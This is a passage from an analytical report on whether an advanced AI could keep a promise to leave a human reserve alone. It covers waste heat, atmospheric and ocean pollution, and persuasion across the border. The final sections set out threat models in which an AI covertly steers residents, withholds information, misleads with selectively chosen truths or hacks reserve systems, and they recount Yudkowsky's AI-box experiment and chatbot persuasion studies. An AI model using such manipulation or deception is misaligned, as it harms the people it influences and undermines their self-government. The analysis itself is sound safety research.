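### Is AI's heat already close to a limit?

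Zhu and Zhu argue that it could be, and that humans have less than 6.5 years before heat breaches a critical planetary threshold. They get this number in three steps:

1. They take the Earth to be 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, which they treat as a tipping point for the world's ecosystems.
2. They multiply by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree, 4.76 × 10²³ joules, which gives a remaining "buffer" of 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
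3. They divide by the heat that the Earth is now gaining, 1.36 watts per square metre or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.

The division is correct. But the 1.36 watts is the Earth's whole energy imbalance, the gap between what the planet absorbs and what it radiates, and it comes mostly from greenhouse gases trapping the Sun's heat. Zhu and Zhu say that carbon emissions are the main driver and that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor". The 6.5 years is their estimate for a world without AI, so it is a claim about global warming. It also depends on treating 1.5 °C as a point where damage suddenly jumps, but governments chose that figure as a target, and damage increases with warming both below and above it.

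Waste heat alone would fill the same buffer much more slowly than the whole imbalance would. At 0.04 watts per square metre, the heat from all human energy use would take about 220 years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put AI at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, though the data they plot seem to cover data centres of every kind. That share is roughly 50 gigawatts, or 0.0001 watts per square metre, and would take some 85,000 years to fill the buffer (arithmetic).

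Even these times are too short, because they ignore the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates to space. A steady 0.04 watts per square metre would warm the Earth by about 0.03 K and no further, so it would never use up the 0.3 K buffer. That would take a steady 0.4 watts per square metre or so, ten times the present amount (arithmetic).

Zhu and Zhu also describe a runaway scenario, in which unchecked AI growth uses up the buffer in four to five years. By their figures, AI would have to add between 200 and 430 terawatts on average over those years, or 10 to 20 times what humanity uses now, starting from about a twentieth of a terawatt (arithmetic).

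An earlier paper, Zhu and Zhu's *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), argues more generally that heat will constrain AI within decades, before data or capital does. Its model includes a planetary limit on the rate of heat release, but the limit appears only as a symbol in an equation. In the paper, AI exceeds this limit when AI-managed production reaches ten times today's human-managed production, but that figure is only an illustration. The argument relies on the claim that the Earth is already shedding heat at close to its maximum rate.

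There is a limit to how much heat the Earth can radiate to space, but it's a long way off. Once the air is hot and wet enough, further warming hardly increases the heat that escapes. The usual estimates of this limit are around 280 to 300 watts per square metre, and the Earth radiates about 240 today. It would take something like 40 to 60 watts of waste heat per square metre, a thousand times the present amount or more, to push the Earth past the limit, and the oceans would then boil away.

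### Machines that run on sunlight

This section has so far assumed that the AI gets its energy from fuel, such as uranium or the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in seawater. Fuel adds heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. A solar panel uses energy that was arriving anyway, so Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe.

That's only true of a panel that is no darker than the ground it covers. Pale desert might reflect 35% of the sunlight that falls on it, and a panel 10%. In a sunny place that gets 250 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, each square metre of panel absorbs about 62 watts more than the sand did. If the panel turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, it also produces about 62 watts of power, so each watt of electricity from the desert adds about one watt of heat to the planet. All of this extra heat comes from the darker surface.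 The electricity also becomes heat when the machines use it, but that energy is already counted in the sunlight the panel absorbed (arithmetic).

This is still much better than nuclear power, which gives off about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity because most of a reactor's heat never becomes electricity. Solar panels over dark forest or open sea would add almost no heat, though they would damage the forest. An AI could also coat its panels to reflect the wavelengths they can't use.

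On a large scale, the warming would depend heavily on where the panels were and how they were coated. If an AI covered a third of all land with such panels, and that land was as bright as desert, it would get about 3,000 terawatts of electricity, 160 times humans' total energy use today. The panels would also add about 6 watts per square metre to the planet's heat, enough for 2 K of warming without feedbacks and nearly 5 K with them (arithmetic). An estimate based only on the AI's energy use could be wrong by several degrees, because the warming also depends on whether the panels stand on sand or float at sea.

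### How soon it could happen

Balbi and Lingam found that if energy use kept growing by 1% a year, a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from fuels or from starlight. At that rate, waste heat would take about 320 years to rise from today's level to 1 watt per square metre, and nearly 800 years to reach 100 (arithmetic).

Nachtrieb and Smith did a similar calculation with faster growth. World energy use grew by about 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, but they put the recent growth of AI's electricity demand at 15% a year. They calculate the time to each limit by dividing a fixed number by the growth rate. The table lists the years to each limit at three growth rates, calculated from their numbers.

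| Limit | 1% a year | 3% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
| Fusion has used up the deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Growth would need expansion faster than light | 4,360 | 1,343 | 237 |

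Waste heat would limit an AI that stayed on Earth long before it ran out of energy. The oceans hold enough deuterium to last about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If energy use grew 15% a year, the deuterium would last less than 150 years, and waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water about 80 years before the fuel ran out.

Nachtrieb and Smith get 67 years by assuming that all human energy use, 633 exajoules a year, grows at 15% a year. Only AI's energy use has grown that fast, and it is a small part of the total. If AI's electricity use grows at 15% and everything else at 2%, the rates in their own simulation, the surface reaches 100 °C after about 105 years (arithmetic). Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the paper concludes that collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step". That doesn't make the sums wrong,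 but it is a reason to check the assumptions behind them.

In another respect, they are too optimistic. Their model leaves out the greenhouse effect, and in it, heating the surface to 100 °C takes about 870 watts per square metre. If the limit on how much heat Earth can radiate to space is where climate physicists think it is, the oceans would be lost at less than a tenth of that. Waste heat would reach that level in under 50 years if all energy use grew at 15% a year. People in a reserve would be in trouble long before then. The same growth reaches 1 watt per square metre in about 22 years, or about 60 if only AI's energy use grows that fast (arithmetic).

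A superintelligent AI that could build its own factories might grow much faster than 15% a year. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses two methods to estimate how fast robots could build more robots once AI had automated physical work. One compares the value of a year's output from American factories with the value of the factories themselves. The other calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another. Both suggest that the number of robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology, although another passage gives a few years, and Forethought describes the paper as a rough research note.

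The doubling time would then shrink, because manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three, the first doubling takes a year, and no doubling takes less than six weeks, about the time a rat population needs in good conditions. Starting from 100,000 robots that use 100 watts each, as a human body does, the robots would be giving off 1 watt per square metre in about seven years. If the first doubling took three years, it would take nearly 20 years (arithmetic). Neither figure includes the mines and factories the robots would need, which could slow the growth and would add to the heat.

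Forethought estimates the Earth's "carrying capacity" at 10¹⁴ robots running on 10¹⁶ watts, ten times the limit in *Nanomedicine*. If the power came from fusion, the waste heat would be at least 20 watts per square metre, enough to warm the Earth by some 6 K without feedbacks and perhaps 15 K with them. Forethought assumes solar power instead, using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At the panel efficiency in the desert example, this would take about 160 million square kilometres of panels, which is more than the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land (arithmetic) and would leave no room for a reserve.

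Heat would also limit how fast the machines could grow. In his 2000 paper, Freitas imagined self-copying machines that consumed all life on Earth as raw material. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, they would need about 20 months. Faster machines would warm it more, which he found somewhat reassuring because anyone monitoring the temperature would get a warning.

Temperature would be a poor warning of waste heat from machines that multiply this quickly, because the oceans take so long to heat up. With Zhu and Zhu's figure for the heat capacity of the climate, a year at 1 watt per square metre warms the Earth by only about 0.03 °C, less than the usual difference from one year to the next. If the AI's waste heat doubles every year, the Earth has warmed by about 0.05 °C when that heat passes 1 watt per square metre, and by only about 0.4 °C three years later,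 when it reaches 8 watts. If the AI then stopped growing but kept its machines running, about 6 °C of warming would eventually follow (arithmetic).

Switching the machines off would help much more quickly than ending carbon dioxide emissions would, because the machines' waste heat would stop and air and surface water would begin to cool at once.

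## How could the air, the ozone layer or the oceans be changed from outside?

Many of the chemicals that machines release would stay in the air or the sea long after the machines were switched off, and would spread beyond the places where they were released.

### How far a chemical travels

Winds carry a gas around the hemisphere where it is released within a month or two, and across the equator in about a year. Whether the gas reaches a reserve therefore depends mostly on how long it lasts. Rain washes smoke out of the lower air within days, so smoke mainly harms people downwind. A gas that lasts more than a few years spreads almost evenly over the planet, so the reserve's distance from the factory no longer matters.

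A longer-lasting substance also builds up more. If machines release it at a steady rate, the amount in the air levels off at the yearly release multiplied by the lifetime in years. At a million tonnes a year, smoke that lasts ten days never exceeds about 27,000 tonnes in the air. CFC-12, a refrigerant gas that lasts about a century, would eventually reach about 100 million tonnes if released at the same rate. Fifty years after the machines stopped, about 60% of the CFC-12 would remain (figures calculated from the lifetimes).

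| Substance | How long it lasts | Where it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke and dust in the lower air | Days to two weeks | Up to a few thousand km downwind |
| Smoke in the stratosphere, more than about 10 km up | Months to a few years | A hemisphere or the whole planet |
| CFC-12 | About 100 years | The whole planet |
| Carbon dioxide | Centuries, and part of it for many thousands of years | The whole planet and the sea |
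| Carbon tetrafluoride | About 50,000 years | The whole planet |

Carbon tetrafluoride is a concern because it comes from two industries that an AI would probably expand. Aluminium smelters give it off, and chip factories use it to etch silicon. It is harmless to breathe, but it traps thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Industry releases roughly 15,000 tonnes a year today. At a thousand times that rate, it would add 1 watt per square metre of heating to the whole planet in about 11 years (arithmetic). A later change of policy would not undo this unless someone found a way to filter a few parts per billion out of the entire atmosphere.

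### What the sea takes up

The oceans absorb about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit. There it forms a weak acid, which has lowered the pH of surface water by about 0.1 since industrialisation began, an increase of about 25% in hydrogen ions. That makes it harder for corals and many shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. The deep ocean takes around a thousand years to mix, so the surface will recover slowly.

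An AI could use a sunshade to hold the Earth's temperature steady while its factories released large amounts of carbon dioxide. The gas would still acidify the oceans, so a reserve that relied on fishing could lose its food even without warming.

Other damage stays closer to its source. Every summer, fertiliser from farms along the Mississippi feeds algae in the Gulf of Mexico. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen near the seabed. The resulting dead zone often covers more than 10,000 square kilometres, and some of the farms are over a thousand kilometres inland. A machine zone upstream of a reserve could do the same to the reserve's coast.

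### The hole above a protected continent

Antarctica is probably the closest thing the world has had to a reserve. The Antarctic Treaty, signed in 1959, keeps the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste there. Its signatories have largely kept to it, but chemicals from refrigerators and spray cans used thousands of kilometres away still destroyed much of the ozone layer above the continent.

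The ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), such as CFC-12, don't react with anything in the lower air, so they last long enough to rise into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, and further reactions free the chlorine to do this again thousands of times.

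Most of the chlorine would end up locked in harmless compounds. But in the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from those compounds. When the Sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys the ozone within weeks. CFCs did the most damage over Antarctica, where people had released almost none of them, because the stratosphere there was the coldest.

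The British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic on a voyage to Antarctica and back in the early 1970s. He and his co-authors wrote in 1973 that the CFCs posed no conceivable hazard. British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 from measurements at two Antarctic stations. One is now Ukraine's Vernadsky base, and the National Antarctic Scientific Center of Ukraine's *Scientists record the shortest ozone hole since 2019* credits it with the discovery, though most accounts credit the other station, Halley. The hole is the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone overhead, compared with a typical 300 elsewhere.

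Smith and colleagues (1992), in *Ozone Depletion*, estimated from measurements that the extra ultraviolet light cut plankton growth at the edge of the Antarctic sea ice by at least 6 to 12%.

The ozone hole over Antarctica still opens every spring, nearly four decades after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out CFCs and similar gases. According to NASA (2025), it reached 22.86 million square kilometres on 9 September 2025, about one and a half times the area of Antarctica. But its average size in the peak weeks was the fifth smallest since 1992, and it closed on 1 December, the earliest date since 2019.

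One small hole is weaker evidence of recovery than falling chlorine, because colder years produce larger holes whatever the chlorine level. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. With the chlorine levels of 25 years ago, the 2025 hole would have been more than 2.6 million square kilometres larger. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. The next is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

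If that projection holds, the damage will have lasted about 80 years after governments agreed to stop causing it. An AI that broke a similar limit only once could still harm three generations of people in a reserve.

The Montreal Protocol also worked under favourable conditions. The people who made and used CFCs lived under the same ozone layer and could get skin cancer themselves, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. An AI would have much less at stake, because although ultraviolet light makes some plastics brittle, paint can protect machines from it.

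### Rockets and burning satellites

Even if the reserve covered the whole Earth, leaving no AI factories upwind, the AI could change the upper atmosphere by letting worn-out satellites burn up there.

Human satellites are already changing the stratosphere on a small scale. Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Metals from Spacecraft Reentry in Stratospheric Aerosol Particles*, sampled the stratosphere from research aircraft and found that about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft. Ferreira and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry*, simulated a 250 kg satellite burning up and found that it would leave about 30 kg of aluminium oxide as tiny particles. They estimated that satellites left about 17 tonnes of it in 2022. Aluminium oxide helps chlorine destroy ozone without being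 used up. The particles may take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer, so the damage from today's satellites may still be to come.

Rockets also pollute on the way up. Some solid-fuel boosters release chlorine, and kerosene engines leave soot, which stays in the stratosphere for years and warms it. Revell and colleagues (2025), in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, modelled 2,040 launches a year by 2030, about eight times the number in 2024. In the model, ozone fell by about 0.3% averaged over most of the world and by about 4% over Antarctica in spring. This loss is small compared with the damage from CFCs, but it would delay the ozone layer's recovery.

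Orbiting data centres would add far more satellites. Google announced in November 2025 that it would test its AI chips in orbit, and SpaceX applied in 2026 for up to a million satellites. If a million satellites each weighed a tonne and lasted five years, 200,000 tonnes would burn up each year and, at Ferreira's ratio, leave 24,000 tonnes of aluminium oxide, about 1,400 times the 2022 amount. Replacing the satellites would take 2,000 launches a year with a rocket that carried 100 tonnes. Revell and colleagues modelled almost the same number of launches, but their result doesn't carry over directly. SpaceX's Starship burns methane, which produces no chlorine and probably less soot than kerosene, though few people have measured the soot in flight.

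Nobody knows what 24,000 tonnes a year would do, because nobody has observed anything like it. A superintelligent AI could avoid the risk by making satellites from other materials or by sending dead ones away from the Earth. Humans would have to ask for this specifically, because people don't normally think of a falling satellite as an attack. If the reserve's border is higher than about 80 km, where most satellites burn up, each falling satellite also counts as an entry.

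### Would machines use up what humans need?

The examples so far involve carelessness or accident, but some writers argue that a machine-run economy would tend to make the Earth unliveable even if nobody in it meant to.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells such a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, faster than banks or regulators can follow, and form what Critch calls a "production web". People get cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone is being harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which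 humans need and machines don't.

No single company in the story decides to kill anyone. This is a problem for a territorial guarantee, because every company could keep a promise to stay out of the reserve and truthfully say that it caused only a tiny share of the damage.

Critch gives no quantities, and the three resources differ in how easily they could be lost to an AI outside the reserve. An AI can't carry off the reserve's farmland without entering, although the weather above it can change. Drinking water is easier to lose, since an AI upstream could divert a river.

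Oxygen would be very hard to use up. The air is 20.9% oxygen, and US workplace rules class anything below 19.5% as oxygen-deficient. To lower the air to that level, machines would have to remove about 8 × 10¹⁶ kg of oxygen. Burning fossil fuels uses up about 38 billion tonnes a year, so removing that much would take about two thousand years at today's rate, or about two years at a thousand times that rate (calculated from these figures).

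Other things would go wrong before the two years were up. Burning fuel a thousand times faster would release over 30 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to warm it by about 10 K without feedbacks. Carbon dioxide would rise to about 1% of the air, some 25 times today's level, if none of it dissolved in the sea. The fuel would also run out, because two years of burning at that rate would take about 21,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly four times a common estimate of all the carbon in recoverable fossil fuels (arithmetic).

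Air with 19.5% oxygen isn't dangerous in itself, either. At sea level, it would feel like living about 600 metres up, a little lower than Madrid. The workplace limit is strict because low oxygen in a tank or a cellar usually means some other gas is pushing it out. Machines would have to remove about five times as much oxygen as it takes to reach 19.5% to make the coast feel like La Paz, 3,600 metres up (arithmetic).

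A growing machine economy might even add oxygen to the air, because most useful metals, like silicon, come out of the ground bound to it. Refining a kilogram of silicon from sand with electricity would free about 1.1 kg of oxygen. An AI that wanted to prevent rust would find it easier to paint its metal than to remove oxygen from the air. It would have to store the oxygen, which as a liquid would fill about 70,000 cubic kilometres, or three times the volume of Lake Baikal (arithmetic).

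### The substrate-needs argument

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates research at AI Safety Camp, make a broader claim, which Will Petillo (2024) summarises in *Substrate Needs Convergence*. They argue that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem would evolve towards expanding itself and would in the long run make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, whatever values it started with. If they are right, a territorial guarantee would fail even if the AI had made it sincerely.

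Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) sets out the argument in nine steps, starting from the premise that no AI can foresee every effect of its own actions, especially when it keeps repairing and rebuilding itself. This is surely true, but an AI can correct many errors that it didn't foresee, just as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast.

Next, some parts of the machinery will by chance behave in ways that help them spread, and natural selection will favour those parts. Petillo compares them to cancer cells that escape the immune system. Selection does work this way wherever copies vary and pass on their differences, so the risk depends on how much variation an AI would allow. A commenter on Ellen's *the convergent dynamic we missed* points out that copies of an AI could constantly check each other's software and shut down any that had changed. Ellen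 replies that such checks catch flipped bits but can't be extended to problems such as interactions across a whole network of factories. He has a point, because a checksum shows only that a copy is faithful, and the design being copied could itself be harmful. But a harmful design that is copied without changes doesn't evolve, and the AI would have time to notice its effects.

The argument then depends on its strongest claim, that keeping the machinery true to its original goals takes more control than any system could ever have. Petillo says that proving this is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked for the proof, Ellen replied with a long comment on how hard it is to convey and agreed that this step is the main crux. A limit on control doesn't show that the errors must grow, because some systems damp errors down instead of amplifying them. The argument works only if a machine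 civilisation always amplifies them.

Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the process would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Landry gives reasons to expect it to be fast, such as machines being able to copy parts in days or months, but he gives no calculation.

The claim that machine needs and human needs are incompatible looks weaker than Petillo makes it sound. He calls it uncontroversial and gives the example of silicon wafers, which factories make with deadly heat and chemicals. But the heat stays inside furnaces, in rooms kept at about 21 °C, and the factories need large amounts of very clean water. Ellen also argues that hardware can stand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, but that shows only that machines could survive on a ruined Earth, not that they would need one.

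A more modest version of the argument still holds. People who poison their surroundings eventually suffer for it, which gives them a reason to stop. Petillo notes that AI has no such built-in incentive. Even if the machines had no need for dirty air, they would let the air get dirty if cleaning it took resources and dirty air did them no harm.

Roman Yen summarises Landry's version in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. In Landry's version, humans could survive only behind a barrier between the living and the machine environments, which the machines would have to maintain. The barrier could never fail, because a single pinhole would let in something that multiplied until it had consumed everything. A barrier against self-copying machines might have to be that good, although people do sometimes wipe out an invasive species that they find early. Pollution doesn't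 require a perfect barrier, because a small leak of most gases does only a small amount of harm, which the reserve can tolerate.

The same commenter suggests that an AI could keep most of its machinery on planets where no humans live. Ellen objects that this assumes the AI would stay friendly, which is the point in dispute. Her objection is fair, but distance would still help, because factories on Mercury can't acidify the Earth's oceans, whatever they evolve into, unless some of their descendants come back.

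### Lovelock's cool Earth

Lovelock, who had judged CFCs harmless, became famous for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he argued that future machines would have good reason to look after the planet. He called these machines cyborgs, though they would have no human parts.

According to Euronews (2019), he argues that neither humans nor cyborgs can tolerate more than about 50 °C, so both would want to prevent severe warming. In an excerpt published by Nautilus, he writes that the cyborgs will need the whole organic world to keep the Earth cool, "initially at least". His reason, as reported by NZ Herald, is that plants and plankton cool the planet in ways that silicon life couldn't manage alone. For example, a conifer stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water.

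If Lovelock is right, the substrate-needs argument is wrong about temperature, at least for machines that stay on Earth. But although people and machines would share an interest in keeping the Earth cool, machines could tolerate more heat. If the Earth's average temperature rose by 15 degrees, to 30 °C, much of the tropics would be deadly for people while the machines were still well within Lovelock's limit. Many of today's chips keep working above 80 °C, so the limit for machines may be much higher than he thought.

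A planet can also be cool without supporting life. Euronews mentions that the cyborgs might spread mirrors over large areas of the Earth's surface. The mirrors would cool the ground without forests, but they would not protect the ozone layer or make the sea less acidic.

An AI might also prefer the Earth colder than people do. Yen notes that machines take great heat to build but run more efficiently in the cold. An AI with most of its computers on the ground might therefore save energy by shading the planet, and the temperature that suited its computers could ruin the reserve's harvests.

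## Can messages from outside defeat the guarantee?

Unlike smoke or waste heat, a message works only on people who take it in, but it could persuade the residents to open the border themselves. They might vote to change the reserve's rules, invite the AI's machines in or sign the land away. The AI would have kept its promise, because it entered only when asked. A territorial guarantee therefore protects a reserve only while its residents want to keep it, and an AI may be able to change what they want.

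Yudkowsky tried a small version of this in 2002. He played an AI locked inside a computer, exchanging typed messages with a guard played by a volunteer who was sure that no AI could talk its way out. The first two volunteers both let him out. He lost some later rounds with higher stakes and has never published the conversations, so the experiment is weak evidence. But a superintelligent AI could talk to a whole population for as many years as it liked.

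### Four routes across the border

The AI can openly argue its case by radio, by letter or in a chat window without any of its machines or agents being inside the reserve. If this counted as entry, every stray broadcast would be a breach.

Covert manipulation would look the same to someone watching only the border. An AI might run a friendly advice service without disclosing that it runs the service or why. No machine crosses the border, and residents who repeat the advice aren't the AI's agents in any ordinary sense. People who knowingly take its money to spread its messages probably are, and a guarantee could count using them as entry.

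The AI can also control what residents learn. If their search engine, translator or scientific adviser runs on the AI's computers outside the reserve, the AI can leave out information. This isn't entry either, because the AI does harm by withholding something, as it would by blocking sunlight with a shade in space.

Breaking into computer networks comes closest to entry. If the AI plants code on a hospital's computers and that code makes its own decisions, it is best to treat the code as an agent inside the reserve. It is less clear whether the AI has entered if it only sends commands from outside, but it could still switch off the ventilators. AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations in 2026, so the risk is real. A guarantee would be better if it counted any unauthorised control of a machine in the reserve as entry, wherever the code runs. That rule would still not settle the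 case of a resident who hands over a password because the AI gave a good reason.

### How far a conversation moves people

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after they talk to a chatbot that argues for it. A control group chats about something else.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes what is probably the largest published trial, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 language models. Their views moved by about 10 points on average, and the conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message. Models were most persuasive when they packed in facts, while tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. But according to a Bloomberg column carried by investor.bg, the accuracy of one model's claims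 fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to load people with information.

A second set of trials covered elections. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the US, changed how they said they would vote. If a reserve were going to vote 55 to 45 to keep its border closed, and one in ten of the majority switched, it would instead vote 50.5 to 49.5 to open it.

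These trials compared AI with adverts or with no persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with skilled human persuaders. The preprint, first released in June 2026, comes from a team based mainly at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, each conversation concerned one of ten UK policies and typically lasted 14 minutes.

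The human persuaders had strong incentives. Members of the public competed in a four-round tournament, and the researchers selected roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. The best persuader in each group could win £1,000.

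| Persuader | Shift in views, compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the human persuaders was reliably better than the AI.

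The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered within a second, in about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

In a fourth experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Their conversations increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI's.

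People can also act without changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The approaches that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. An AI that wanted the border opened might therefore concentrate on getting people who already favor opening it to vote.

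### How long it lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

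Some other effects fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), talking for five minutes with a chatbot that played a Republican made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of that effect was gone a week later. In the election and policy trials, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the US. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgement that were at least as large two weeks later as on the day of the conversation, but it tested only about 50 people.

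All of these effects come from one encounter or a few, and nobody knows how they would combine over many. Suppose that a resident has one conversation a month for a year, and that about 40% of each conversation's effect remains after a month and about 15% after ten. If each conversation only replaced what was left of the one before, the resident would be about 5 points from their original view at the end of the year. If the leftovers added up, they would be about 30 points away, enough to turn a firm opponent into a supporter. No experiment has tested which is closer to the truth, and none has lasted anything like the decades an AI might have.

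Simon thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. The participants in these studies were paid to listen, and most voters are not. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI could persuade people in the world as well as it does in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results. He finds no evidence of this.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's chatbots could persuade a country to give up its territory. It is less reassuring about a superintelligent AI, which could get people's attention by being useful. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid to. The AI may not need a mass audience. If a few dozen officials decide who crosses the border, it only has to reach them, and officials tend to want good advice.

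### Influence that people don't notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment on covert steering with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant chose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so these were no better than the others on average. When a search engine put sponsored books near the top of the results, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would give. When a chatbot was instructed to push sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one.

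Chatbots that were also told to hide what they were doing still got 40.7% of participants to choose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% noticed any bias. Warning people beforehand and labelling the books as sponsored barely helped, since 55.5% still chose one.

An AI could steer people even more quietly by changing what they read. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Oxford Internet Institute) describes an experiment in which researchers asked language models to improve people's social media posts. The models shifted the posts' positions on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty, even when told to keep the meaning. In simulations based on real networks of X and Facebook users, these small shifts added up and gradually moved opinion across the network. The researchers also traced a bias in how X's chatbot explained posts about abortion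 to a single line in its instructions.

If residents read outside news through the AI's translator, every foreign report could be slightly biased, and they would have no originals to compare it with. They might also get worse at judging claims for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people were much better at telling true claims from false ones with a chatbot's help, but their accuracy without it fell over four weeks.

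### Which influence should count as a breach?

If the guarantee counts every influence as a breach, the AI can't send a cure for a disease, warn of an approaching asteroid or answer a question honestly. It also can't help people think better. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that talking with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect hadn't shrunk after two weeks. Many residents would want that kind of influence.

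A rule against lying would allow all of this, though it would do some good. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories, but that telling it to give only accurate information made it much worse at this. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so an honest AI has little true evidence to offer for them. But there are true things to say both for and against opening a border. The AI could truthfully report that nobody in the neighbouring zone has died of cancer for ten years, and that 400 people died of it in the reserve's hospital last year. It could leave out that people in the neighbouring zone can't leave, or can't repair anything they depend on.

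A speaker can mislead a listener by choosing which truths to tell, even if every sentence passes a fact-check. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of claims a persuader made predicted how far people's views moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Persuaders who made more false claims seemed hardly less honest to listeners.

Consent looks like a better line because adults can choose what to listen to, but it would not fully protect the reserve. A rule that the AI may speak only to people who ask would stop unwanted messages, and it resembles the international rule that lets states argue with each other but not coerce each other. However, people agree to a conversation before they know how it will affect them. More than half of the book buyers who were warned that the chatbot would promote certain books still chose one of those books. Residents also share the border,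 though each can consent only for themselves. If 51% choose to listen and then vote to open it, the other 49% lose the reserve without having agreed to hear anything.

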